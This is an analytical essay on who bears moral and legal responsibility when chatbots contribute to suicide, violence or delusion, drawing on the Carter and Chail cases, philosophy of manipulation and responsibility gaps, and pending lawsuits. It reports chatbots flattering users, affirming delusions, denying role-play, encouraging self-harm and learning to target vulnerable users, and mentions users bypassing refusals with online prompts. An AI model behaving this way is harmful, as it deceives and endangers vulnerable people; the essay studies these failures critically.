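In 2014, Conrad Roy, an 18-year-old with depression, died by suicide in Massachusetts. Michelle Carter, who was 17 and had a relationship with him mostly by phone and text message, had urged him for days to go through with it. During the attempt he became frightened and moved out of danger. By her later account, she told him over the phone to go back. She did not call for help.

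In 2016 the state's highest court let the prosecution go ahead. It reasoned that the "coercive quality" of Carter's words could have overwhelmed Roy's will, as Kafker (2019) recalled in a later opinion for the same court, *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter*. In 2017 a judge without a jury convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter and ordered her to serve 15 months in jail.

The trial judge found that Roy caused his own actions until he moved out of danger, which broke the "chain of self-causation". He convicted Carter for telling Roy to return and then failing to get help, not for her earlier messages. This reasoning reverses the usual argument from free choice, because the choice that broke the chain was Roy's decision to stop.

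Carter appealed, arguing that the evidence did not show she had caused the death and that the conviction punished speech. The court upheld the conviction in 2019. A summary for police officers, Lexipol's *Commonwealth v. Carter, 115 N.E.3d 559 (Mass. 2019)*, quotes the court's response that it was punishing "reckless or wanton words causing death" and not words alone. The court called causation in suicide "an incredibly complex inquiry" but found the evidence sufficient. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2020.

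The obvious criticism is that coercion normally involves a threat or physical power. Carter made no threat and was miles away, and Roy was legally an adult who had thought about suicide long before. If persistent urging can count as coercion, it is hard to say where persuasion ends and coercion begins. Carter also argued that manslaughter law was too vague for people to know which words were criminal. The evidence on the decisive point was also thin, because it came from a text message she sent to a friend two months after Roy's death.

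Some of these worries are less serious than they seem. The court had said in 2016 that it was not dealing with someone who comforts a terminally ill person, and the trial judge's narrow finding leaves most encouragement outside the crime. But that narrowness also limits how far the case applies to chatbots, because it supports the view that words can cause a death when they push a wavering person back towards it more than the view that weeks of sympathetic agreement can. Carter's guilt also required recklessness, which a chatbot lacks if it is not a moral agent.

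### R v Chail

The dates in Chail's case weaken the claim that his Replika companion, Sarai, drove him to Windsor Castle. According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), Chail had the idea of killing the Queen early in 2021 and bought his crossbow on 9 November, before he joined Replika on 2 December. He entered the castle grounds just over three weeks after joining.

Two psychiatrists who disagreed about much else both thought that the chatbot, Sarai, may have made Chail more determined. Dr Brown, who treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, believed that he had been psychotic and that his loneliness and suicidal state made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, did not think Chail had been psychotic, but said that the supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions.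 On 22 December Chail asked Sarai whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the reply reassured him.

Sarai's replies may also have helped give Chail a motive. He told Brown that the prospect of being with Sarai in the afterlife was "quite a big motivating factor". Chail himself had raised the idea of meeting after death, and on Christmas Eve the chatbot agreed that death would unite them.

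But on 11 December, when Chail said he would probably die, the same chatbot, Sarai, replied that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live. He later told police that he remembered these words while hiding in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of them. Hilliard accepted this explanation. If it is true, the chatbot contributed both to his plan and to his decision to abandon it.

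Hilliard treated Sarai mainly as part of Chail's illness. He found that by Christmas Day Chail was psychotic and had the delusion that he was communicating with an angel through the app. He still held that Chail's responsibility was "significant". Before he became psychotic, Chail had formed the plan and applied for military and police jobs to get closer to the Queen. He had also hidden his preparations from others.

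Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, to begin with treatment at Broadmoor, and a further five years on licence. He took roughly a sixth off each of the three sentences for mental disorder. He made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement, and he did not need to measure its effect because only Chail was before the court. The case shows that a court can find a man responsible despite a chatbot's encouragement, but it does not establish that the encouragement made no difference or that Replika's maker bore no responsibility.

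### What makes a choice less free

In law, a person's later decision doesn't always break the chain of causation. In the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the legal theorist Michael Moore lists conditions the person must meet for the decision to break it. Among other things, that person must be free of coercion, must not be very young or insane, and must have a motive that the earlier actor did not supply.

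English cases show that a person's own choice can break the causal link between someone else's act and the harm, but does not always do so. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), a man prepared heroin for an adult who chose to take it and died. According to the study guide PastPaperHero, the House of Lords held that this informed choice broke the causal link. In *R v Wallace* (2018), a man chose euthanasia after an attack left him with catastrophic injuries. The Court of Appeal ruled that a jury could still find that the attacker had caused his death, since the victim would have had no reason to choose euthanasia without the injuries.

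An adolescent's decision is harder to call free and informed, because adolescents have less experience to help them judge what they read. Gardner describes a 1970 case in which young offenders in the care of a government department damaged yachts. The court did not treat their predictable misbehaviour as breaking the chain of causation. A 16-year-old can still make real choices, so age alone does not settle whether a particular decision was free.

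How psychosis affects the answer depends on its role in the decision. Chail's plan existed before his psychosis, which is largely why Hilliard held him responsible. Suppose instead that a man with psychosis comes to believe, over weeks of talking with a chatbot, that his neighbour is poisoning him, and attacks the neighbour for that reason. He acts deliberately, but on a belief that came from his illness and perhaps from the chatbot. His decision is then part of the harm that needs explaining, so using it as proof that the chatbot's influence had ended would be circular.

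A suicidal crisis can narrow a person's view of the alternatives. The wish to die often passes or comes mixed with a wish to live, so a reply at such a moment can matter a great deal. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* describes the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, who was 16. His parents allege that when he worried they would blame themselves, ChatGPT replied that he did not owe them his survival. If the allegation is accurate, ChatGPT argued against a reason for living that he had raised himself. Another lawsuit concerns Zane Shamblin, who was 23. His parents cannot rely on his age, so his state of mind is likely to matter more.

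Dependence is harder to assess. People depend on husbands, priests and doctors without losing the ability to choose. But Hart and Honoré counted authority, along with threats and lies, among the ways one person can cause another to act. A chatbot may have that kind of authority over a user who has stopped consulting anyone else, but not over one who would merely miss it.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

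Manipulation also makes a choice less free, but it is disputed whether a system without intentions can manipulate anyone. Under many theories, it can't. The philosopher Robert Noggle, for example, holds that a manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something inappropriate. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories*, a Cardiff University blog post, treats their view as requiring intention and objects that manipulation is often out in the open. For example, a mother who tells her son that he would visit more if he loved her is not hiding anything.

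The philosopher Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants to affect someone but does not care whether the method reveals good reasons to them. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* explains how this can apply without intention. A website's design can have the function of steering visitors even if nobody at the company meant it to. Its influence is manipulative if it is not accidental and its function is not to help people see their reasons.

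Sycophancy fits this description well. Training on human approval rewards whichever reply people prefer, true or flattering, so it is indifferent to reasons in Klenk's sense. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained is an even clearer example, because it learned, without being instructed to, to find the few simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement.

A definition of manipulation that doesn't require intention may cover too many cases. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives the example of Daniel, who meets someone and suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk and relive an old relationship. The encounter bypasses his reasoning, but the other person has not manipulated him. Klenk's account can exclude this case because the effect on Daniel was accidental, whereas training makes a chatbot give certain replies more often because of their effects.

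His account still counts many ordinary influences as manipulation. A catchy advertising tune is meant to sell soap and reveals no reason to buy it, yet someone who hums it and buys the soap has chosen freely enough. So even if a chatbot manipulated a user in this sense, the user's choice may still have been free. We would also need to know how strong the influence was and how well the user could resist it.

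Klenk told the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute, that negligence in manipulation is always a failing by the manipulator. If a chatbot is not a moral agent, it can't be negligent. Klenk's view can still explain how its replies manipulate someone, but any failing must then belong to people, such as those who chose the training method or released the model without adequate checks.

### Users who steer the system

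Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT for the truth. Other users set out to get a particular answer, rewording a request after a refusal or giving a false reason for it. Suppose a man with no sign of illness wants a chatbot to endorse his plan for revenge on a former employer. He rejects every cautious reply, tells the chatbot to play a character who approves, and carries out the plan. He knows the approval is worthless because he told the chatbot to give it. The chatbot gives him little more than an opportunity, and he would probably have gone ahead without it.

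A transcript can help show whether a user was steering in this way, since it may record who introduced the role-play, whether the user corrected replies that did not suit him, and whether he later treated the answers as true. A user who begins by steering can also come to believe the answers, just as a novelist might come to think a character is real. In that case, his early instructions are little evidence of how free his later decisions were.

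Getting past a safeguard doesn't prove that someone has freely chosen a harm. A suicidal teenager may be clever enough to get around a refusal and still be in no state to make a decision about his life. Builders put fences around swimming pools partly because children try to get in, so a builder who puts up a low fence can't complain that a child misused it by climbing over.

Companies may still describe such behaviour as misuse, as OpenAI has done in its defence against the Raine family. One reply is that a predictable response to an invitation is not misuse. Suppose a chatbot refuses a request but adds that it could help if the purpose were different, and the user then falsely claims that purpose. The refusal suggested the lie. Chail's case contains a simpler invitation. Sarai raised role-play first, asking how he felt about it and proposing a romantic one, so he was using the app as it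 invited him to when he took part.

This reply answers only the charge of misuse. Whether the user chose freely is a separate question. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, a free and informed act can break the chain of causation even when everyone could have predicted it, as when a thief steals an unlocked car. A company can therefore lose the argument about misuse and still claim that the user chose freely. And a user in a crisis may not be choosing freely, even if nobody could have foreseen how they would use the product.

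### The responsibility of competent adults

Honoré had a deeper reason for limiting how far responsibility extends through other people's choices. A student who passes an exam usually owes something to parents, teachers and friends, without whom she might have failed. If we credited all of them equally, the success would no longer be especially hers. He thought the same applies to failures, and that people need to regard some results as their own to have a sense of who they are.

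The fact that users make their own choices is a serious objection to blaming chatbots for whatever their users do. Suppose a woman discusses her marriage with a chatbot, decides to leave her husband and later regrets it. Saying that the chatbot ended her marriage would treat her as unable to weigh advice. It would be worse to infer from a strange belief or an unwise decision that she was never competent. People with mental illnesses have particular reason to fear this inference, because others often use a diagnosis to dismiss what they say. A company that accepted it might also paternalistically restrict what all adults can discuss with its chatbot.

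A person can be fully responsible for an act even if someone else contributed to it. Gardner considers a man who pays another to commit a murder. The killer's agreement does not make the man who paid him innocent, and the killer contributed no less for having been hired. One party's responsibility, in this sense, does not reduce the other's. Hilliard could therefore hold Chail responsible without deciding that Sarai's replies were harmless.

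Respect for adults also requires giving them a fair chance to use their judgement. Brooks asked ChatGPT the questions a careful person would ask before acting, and it gave him false answers. Holding him responsible for then writing his letters may respect him as an adult, but it does not excuse OpenAI for the false answers he relied on when he decided to write them.

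## Who can be held morally responsible?

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for a harm such as Allan Brooks's delusion. The person must have had enough control over what happened, and must have known, or been able to find out, what they were doing. A driver who hits a cyclist because her brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug that the manufacturer mislabelled lacks knowledge, so we excuse both. We would not excuse them if the driver had skipped her car's services or the nurse had ignored an odd colour in the syringe, because their lack of control or knowledge would then be their own fault.

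### Could the chatbot be to blame?

Most philosophers who write about the subject deny that any present AI system is a moral agent, although a chatbot may seem to meet both conditions. It could give other replies, and it can explain why encouraging a delusion is dangerous. But the control that blame requires is the ability to act on reasons, and a chatbot seems to lack this ability if it encourages the delusion anyway. People also act against reasons they accept, but we expect them to recognise the failure and change their behaviour because of it. It is also doubtful that ChatGPT knew, in any sense that matters for blame, that a sleepless man was reading its messages.

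Blame also calls for a response from whoever is blamed. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz) points out that a serious apology expresses remorse, takes responsibility and repairs trust, whereas a chatbot produces apologies because people write them. When ChatGPT told Brooks "That's on me", it made no commitment to treat the next user differently. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (Löhr) finds the same problem in ordinary statements. A doctor who tells a patient that he is not delusional commits herself to that claim, and he is entitled to hold her to it. If a chatbot tells him the same thing, it is unclear whom he can hold to it.

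According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, the philosopher Christian List defends the minority view that AI systems might bear responsibility in the way that organisations do. The comparison has some force, because we blame an oil company for a spill even though it has no brain or feelings. But a company has officers who can explain its reasons, money to pay for repairs, and procedures that it can change and then keep to. A chatbot owns nothing, and its developer can overwrite any policy it seems to have adopted.

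An AI system could become morally responsible if it kept its commitments from one conversation to the next, acted on the reasons it gave even when users pushed against them, and corrected itself in response to criticism without retraining. Some philosophers would also require consciousness. Even if the system were responsible, its developer could share the blame, as an employer can for an employee's conduct.

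### The responsibility gap

If the chatbot is not to blame, the people who made it might be. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that blaming a machine's makers is sometimes unjust. Traditionally, the person using a machine is responsible for harm when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.

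Machines that learn do not fit this division. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adjust their own program to the traffic in the building. A lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift's program had changed since it left the factory, and nobody in the building controlled it. Such errors are unavoidable, since the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

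The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022), Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for what happens in it, so armies should not use weapons for which nobody can be responsible.

A chatbot that feeds a delusion seems to fit Matthias's argument well, because no engineer intended or could have predicted "chronoarithmics". But a chatbot's parameters stay fixed while it talks, so unlike the lift manufacturer, its developer can test the same model that users will get. Long conversations may still go in directions that no test covered.

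More importantly, a developer could expect its model to encourage harmful behavior in some users without being able to predict exactly what the model would say. In 2024, Williams and colleagues had already shown in simulations that a model trained on users' approval could learn to do this to the most vulnerable users. Matthias rejected a version of this argument because a statistic about how well most lifts perform does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors. That is true, but blame rarely requires such detailed foresight. A man who throws bricks off a roof into a crowded street is to blame for the injuries even though he does not know whom he will hit.

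In *Mele's Digital Zygote*, Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025) doubt that developers can foresee even this much. A language model is a neural network whose parameters start as random numbers and change as it processes random batches of data, so training can produce any of a vast number of networks. Søgaard and Stamatiou argue that nobody can sort a network's outputs into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones, so developers must be responsible for all of them or none. They add that people cannot sort the consequences of their own actions this way either, so AI creates no special responsibility gap.

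The argument depends on a strict definition that counts an event as foreseeable only if most people would think it highly probable. But we blame a drunk driver who kills someone on the way home, even though he would probably have arrived safely. A developer likewise needs to consider how likely a harm is and how many people will face the risk.

Sparrow's conclusion applies only partly to chatbots. Most conversations are not matters of life and death, so it would be excessive to ban every chatbot whose errors nobody could answer for. Requiring that someone be answerable is more reasonable for a service that offers a chatbot to suicidal patients. Before it opens, such a service should decide who will answer for its failures.

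### Four kinds of gap

A harmed user may want more than someone to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four problems.

- In a culpability gap, people contribute to a harm but all have legitimate excuses, so nobody deserves blame.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to one another what they did and why.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation for a decision by a public body.
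- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Culpability gaps existed before AI. They often arise because many people each contribute a little, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a self-driving car that depends on a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers and several public agencies. If the car crashes, each party may be able to show that they could not have predicted or prevented it.

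In a delusional spiral, a moral accountability gap can exist even if someone is to blame. When Brooks asked OpenAI for help, he mostly received generic replies. Engineers may be unable to say exactly why a model produced a message, but a company can still explain what it trained the model to do, which dangers it tested for and why it released the model. The gap therefore depends partly on company policy. A public accountability gap would arise only if a public body, such as a health service, had provided the chatbot.

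The available evidence about ChatGPT points most clearly to a gap in active responsibility, since OpenAI approved the April 2025 update without a release test for sycophancy. If staff saw flattery as a matter of style, they may not have realized they had a duty to prevent it. But calling this a "gap" can be misleading, because people may be to blame for failing to notice a duty.

Some doubt that culpability gaps are a serious problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse although nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller think we can accept such failures if the technology reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person involved, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that it is hard to say what reasonable care means for AI, because several companies and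 the user all influence how a system behaves.

The objection is fair, but comparing products can give a rough standard. In the replay experiment by Moore, Mock and colleagues, one company's model endorsed delusions about fifty times as often as another's in response to the same messages. Unless a special reason explains the difference, the first company cannot claim that its failures are as rare as technically feasible.

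### Is there a gap at all?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that machines create a responsibility gap. As Danaher presents the argument, if we can trace responsibility for a harm to human beings, they are responsible. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, then it is a mistake to demand someone to blame, and there is no gap.

Tigard also points out that people often fail to give adequate reasons for their decisions, for example because of unconscious biases, yet we still demand answers from them. *Find the Gap* supports this by noting that gaps in knowledge and control are routine in human life. If such gaps removed all responsibility, we could hardly ever hold anyone responsible.

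The first half of Tigard's argument applies well to a case like Brooks's. If a company's staff ignored warnings or skipped important tests, we can trace the harm to them, although none of them wanted a user to become deluded. But if they took every reasonable precaution, Tigard would have to tell the user that nobody is to blame and that there is no sense in looking further. Nobody may be to blame, as when lightning strikes someone. But unlike lightning, the AI system is something a company sells, so the company may still owe the user an explanation or help in recovering.

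Finding out which half of the argument applies also takes an investigation. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes how our reactions to harm, including demands for answers, help us work out who is responsible. If Brooks had accepted from the start that his demand was mistaken, people might never have learned what the company had failed to do.

### Can a gap be a good thing?

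Danaher accepts that machines create responsibility gaps and argues that we should welcome some of them. He focuses on tragic choices, in which serious obligations conflict and every option leaves a moral stain. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it faces such a choice. People who make these decisions can suffer for years, and others often blame them unfairly. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but this spares people the burden only if we do not then look for a person to blame.

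A chatbot that feeds a delusion does not face a tragic choice, because no serious obligation requires it to tell a man that he has broken modern encryption. By Danaher's standard, this responsibility gap would therefore not be welcome. Deciding whether to end a conversation with a suicidal user who refuses to contact anyone else comes closer to a tragic choice, because ending it may leave the user alone, while continuing may deepen their dependence on the chatbot. Even here, Danaher would allow us to delegate the decision to a chatbot only if we were confident that it was reliable and took account of both dangers. He also wants people to deliberate openly beforehand about whether the choice is tragic.

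According to Danaher, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people keep their responsibility when they delegate. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget and the result is bad, they are still responsible, because they chose to use it. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the outcome is bad. This seems right, but a company's decision is blameless only if it already had good evidence about its system.

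### Chatbots as fictional characters

*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with novelists. Its title refers to Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero kills himself. After the novel appeared, there were reports of more suicides among young men. If we do not hold Goethe responsible for those deaths, it might seem unfair to hold a company responsible for what its chatbot's users do.

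Voinea and colleagues begin with the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction. Walton compared stories to children's games of make-believe, in which an object serves as a prop. A cup can be a stethoscope, for instance, and everyone in the game treats it as one. The text of a novel is also a prop, which sets what readers are meant to imagine. People can feel something like fear at a film about snakes without believing they are in danger.

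On this account, a chatbot's messages are a prop for imagining a character. Voinea and colleagues describe Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She chose his personality, and the chatbot added details, including two other lovers. She said she did not believe he was real but that his effects on her life were. The account explains how users can have strong feelings about a chatbot without being mistaken about what it is.

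Voinea and colleagues then compare three kinds of fiction in four respects.

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's control | Complete over the text, very little after publication | Sets the rules and can update them later | Sets the character's limits and can change them later, but users shape the replies |
| Fictional world | The same for every reader | Partly fixed, partly dependent on the player | Adapts to each user |
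| Engagement | Readers interpret a finished story | Players make choices within rules | Users help create the story |
| Experience | Separate sittings with natural stopping points | Varies, but most games have clear breaks | Available at any time and easy to mix with daily life |

Voinea and colleagues conclude that an AI company is more responsible than a novelist, even though the novelist chooses every word and the company does not choose any particular reply. Under the standard of care they use, people are responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen that their conduct or creation would contribute to it and could have taken steps to reduce the risk.

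A novelist cannot foresee how each reader will react, and cannot change copies people already own. Game developers can do more. Riot Games, for example, monitored players of *League of Legends* for abusive behaviour and built automatic systems to intervene. AI companies can do even more, because they can analyse individual conversations as they happen and alter the product for everyone. After Replika's chatbots sexually harassed users, the company reduced their capacity for erotic role-play. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies are responsible for foreseeable kinds of harm, even though they cannot control each reply.

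Chatbot design adds to this responsibility. Chatbots remember past conversations, imitate empathy and appear in windows that look like ordinary messaging apps. One may tell a user that it missed her when she didn't write. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction because it weakens the barrier between the story and real life. They accept that most users probably distinguish the two, but companies can foresee that some, such as children, will not. They think a company may have to withdraw the product if grave harms continue despite serious efforts to prevent them.

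The comparison with fiction fits some users much better than others. Ayrin knew that she was pretending. Brooks asked whether he was in a role-play, and ChatGPT denied it. He had not agreed to take part in a story, and by then he was not making believe. The idea of leaky fiction partly explains such cases, but it describes how make-believe breaks down more than it shows that Brooks was ever engaged in it. A company could also use the comparison to defend itself, by claiming that its users knew everything was made up. The conclusion about responsibility holds without the theory of fiction, because it depends on what companies can foresee and prevent, which is the same whether or not users are pretending.

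### From being able to monitor to having a duty to

Voinea and colleagues write that monitoring creates an obligation to act when it reveals a risk. This is plausible once a company has found a problem, but it is less obvious that a company must look for problems just because it can. A telephone company could monitor calls to find people who are planning suicide, but few people think it should.

Unlike a telephone company, a chatbot company has a product that writes half of every conversation. The company's duty to check for harm comes from creating the risk, just as someone who digs a hole in a public path has to check that nobody falls in, even if a neighbour has a better view of it. Being able to monitor conversations affects what the duty requires and makes it harder for the company to plead ignorance.

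If a company's duty comes from creating the risk, a company that gives up the ability to monitor its product must take more care before releasing it. A company could escape a duty based on the ability to monitor by deleting its records or releasing a product it could not inspect.

The duty also has limits, because monitoring can harm people. OpenAI estimates that 700 of every million users show signs of mania or psychosis. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Per million users, it would flag 630 correctly and 9,993 wrongly, so only about 6 per cent of those flagged would have such signs. The detector's accuracy is hypothetical, but Voinea and colleagues acknowledge that automated tools often misread sarcasm, idioms and context. If employees had to check each alarm, they would read thousands of private conversations about grief, religion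 or fiction.

There is therefore a strong case that a company must measure how often its model endorses delusions, which it can do through tests and anonymous samples. Whether it must monitor individual users depends partly on what it does when it suspects a problem. A more cautious reply does very little harm to a wrongly flagged user, while a call to the police could do a great deal.

### Five factors

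When several parties are involved, other factors matter besides control and foreseeability. The table lists three and shows what each mainly affects.

| Factor | What to ask about each party | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Did its conduct make a difference to the harm? | Whether it can be to blame for the harm at all |
| Foreseeability | Could it have expected harm of this kind? | How much blame it deserves |
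| Control | Could it have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost? | How much blame it deserves |
| Benefit | Did it gain from the activity that created the risk? | Whether it should help pay for repair |
| Voluntariness | Was its choice free and informed? | Whether it has an excuse |

Benefit is the most disputed of the five. Søgaard and Stamatiou discuss the argument that developers should answer for the bad results of their systems because they gain from the good ones. This would make developers responsible for every harmful output, even those nobody could have prevented. That seems too harsh as a rule for assigning blame, but it is more reasonable as a rule for compensating victims, since a company can treat rare accidents as a cost of doing business. Danaher suggests social insurance funds as another way to compensate victims without blaming anyone. Benefit can still affect blame indirectly,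 for instance if a company kept a design that flattered users because it brought them back.

Voluntariness matters when judging employees as well as users. An engineer who objected to a release but was pressured to approve it deserves less blame than the manager who applied the pressure. There is no agreed formula for combining the factors, and a high score on one does not always compensate for a low score on another. For example, a shareholder may profit from a chatbot without being to blame for anything it does.

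### Three versions of one case

In an invented case, Ruth comes to believe that her dead father is sending her instructions through the number plates of passing cars. Over six weeks of conversation with a chatbot, she becomes certain of it, quits her job and spends her savings following them.

In the first version, Ruth is recently bereaved, barely sleeping and has had psychosis before. She uses the chatbot with its default settings, and the company that trained the model also sells the product. The chatbot's replies affirm her belief that the number plates contain messages and suggest what the messages mean. The company did not know about Ruth, but it knew that people like her would use its product. It deserves serious blame if it had never tested how the model responds to delusions in long conversations. If it had tested this carefully and fixed the problems it found, it may deserve none,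 though it would still owe her an explanation and perhaps help. Ruth deserves little or no blame, because she used the product normally and was losing the ability to judge its answers.

In the second version, Ruth is well and regards the messages as a game. She asks the chatbot to speak as her father and leave out any warnings. When it refuses, she finds a prompt online that gets around this, and when the company restricts her account, she opens another. After a few weeks she starts to believe the replies. Her later decisions may not be free, but she helped to bring that about, much as a drunk driver is responsible for having started to drink. Unlike the driver, though, who knows what alcohol does, Ruth may have had no idea that a game could turn into a delusion, and a notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" would not have told her.

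The company has a better defence in this version, but how good it is depends on how hard the safeguards were to defeat. If Ruth needed days of ingenuity, the company probably did all we could reasonably ask. If she needed only one sentence, which had been circulating for months, the company could easily have done more.

In the third version, Ruth is ill again, but she uses a companion app that a small company, the deployer, has built on another firm's model. In its standing instructions, the deployer tells the model to speak as a dead relative, never to admit that it is a machine, and to ask users why they have stayed away. The deployer deserves a lot of blame because it created the persona, could have foreseen that it would attract grieving people, and earns money each time Ruth renews her subscription.

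The developer may deserve blame too. Its training gave the model a tendency to agree, it receives a fee when the model is used, and it can set rules for its customers or cut them off. If it knew that companies were building companions like this one, and that its model became less cautious when playing a character, it should have acted. It has a better excuse if the deployer lied about the app's purpose. Likewise, the deployer has a partial excuse if the developer falsely assured it that the model was safe for bereaved users.

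Even without such deception, each company may claim that it relied on the other to check. To prevent this, each should run the checks it is best placed to run. The developer can test how its model generally behaves when it plays characters, and the deployer can test the character it has written. A developer that publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download cannot monitor the app or withdraw the model afterwards, so it must meet most of its duties before release.

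### Why blame is not a fixed sum

Blame may not divide into percentages among Ruth, the developer and the deployer, but compensation can. If Ruth lost £20,000 and the deployer repays £15,000, only £5,000 remains for the developer to repay.

A person's blame for a harm does not shrink because others are also to blame. Suppose two nurses each skip the same safety check because each assumes the other will do it, and a patient dies. Neither is only half as negligent as a nurse who skips the check alone. If blame were a fixed sum divided among everyone at fault, a company could reduce its own share by hiring careless contractors.

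For the same reason, a user's carelessness does not make a company less to blame. In the second version of Ruth's case, strong safeguards would make the company less to blame because it took more care, but Ruth's bad behavior alone would not. One party's conduct can reduce another's blame only if it changes what the other could have known or done, as when the deployer lies to the developer.

### Can a company hide behind its chatbot?

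Some critics worry that calling a chatbot a participant gives its maker an excuse. In an interview for Deutsche Telekom's *Keep calm*, the technologist and writer Jaron Lanier says that "everything is still done by people" and that anyone who thinks technology does anything by itself has been fooled. Danaher discusses work by Alan Rubel and others on this danger, known in law and ethics as "agency laundering", in which people obscure their responsibility by handing decisions to a machine. Their example is Facebook, whose automated system had helped advertisers target antisemites. The company promised to change the system but denied responsibility for what had happened, citing the system's complexity. Yet it controlled the system and profited from it partly because it did not have to pay people to check the advertisements.

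Lanier is right about who should answer for a system, but his remark does not show that the system adds nothing. A company can use a chatbot as a scapegoat only if the chatbot's part in the harm reduces the company's blame, and we have no reason to think it does. A chatbot is not a moral agent, so it cannot take blame from anyone. Even if it could be blamed, the company's blame need not shrink, because blame is not a fixed sum. When a dog bites a child, the dog plays an active part in the injury, and that gives us a reason to question its owner.

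Denying that the chatbot took part can protect a company just as well. If a chatbot is only a passive tool, the company can say the user misused it, and there is little reason to examine what it wrote. Evidence that ChatGPT introduced the claim about encryption and explained away Brooks's doubts raises questions about how OpenAI trained the model and why its tests did not reveal the problem. Describing the chatbot's active role therefore strengthens the case against the company, if the company was careless.

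The worry is still justified in practice, because public attention is limited. A headline about what a chatbot "told" a man can lead readers to discuss the chatbot's character instead of the decisions of the people who built it. Writers can reduce this danger by saying who trained the model, who released it and what they knew at the time.

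## What have courts and liability law decided so far?

Legal liability and moral blame have separate tests, and courts have so far applied few of the legal ones to chatbots. Families and former users have filed dozens of lawsuits, but most are at an early stage, and the best-known one ended in a settlement.

An American civil case begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's untested allegations. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss it. The judge then assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would entitle the plaintiff to a legal remedy. Later, the defendant can ask for summary judgment, in which the judge looks at the evidence but leaves real disputes about the facts to a jury. The jury's verdict decides those disputes, unless the parties settle first and leave them unresolved. The table shows how far the main cases had got by early December 2026.

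| Case | Harm | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025, settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Pending with other California cases |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | A killing and a suicide | Pending, with one ruling on procedure |
| Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge suits | Mass shootings | Pending, with motions to dismiss |
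| *K.G.M. v. Meta* | Depression and anxiety in a young social media user | Jury verdict for the plaintiff in March 2026 |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Cost of a plane ticket | Decided for the customer in 2024 |

The only jury verdict in the table concerns social media, and the only final decision about a chatbot concerns an airfare.

### Negligence and strict product liability

Most of the suits claim both negligence and strict product liability. To win in negligence, a plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A company that tested its chatbot thoroughly could therefore win on negligence and still lose on strict liability.

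California has two tests for whether a product's design is defective, as opposed to a single item or the product's warnings. The state's Supreme Court set them out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in reasonably foreseeable use. Under the second, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, which depends partly on whether a safer design was feasible. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

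The second test probably suits chatbots better, because people have few settled expectations about how a chatbot should answer a man who thinks he has broken modern encryption. A plaintiff could cite the replay experiment by Moore, Mock and colleagues as evidence that a safer design was feasible by early 2026, but someone harmed in 2025 would need other evidence.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

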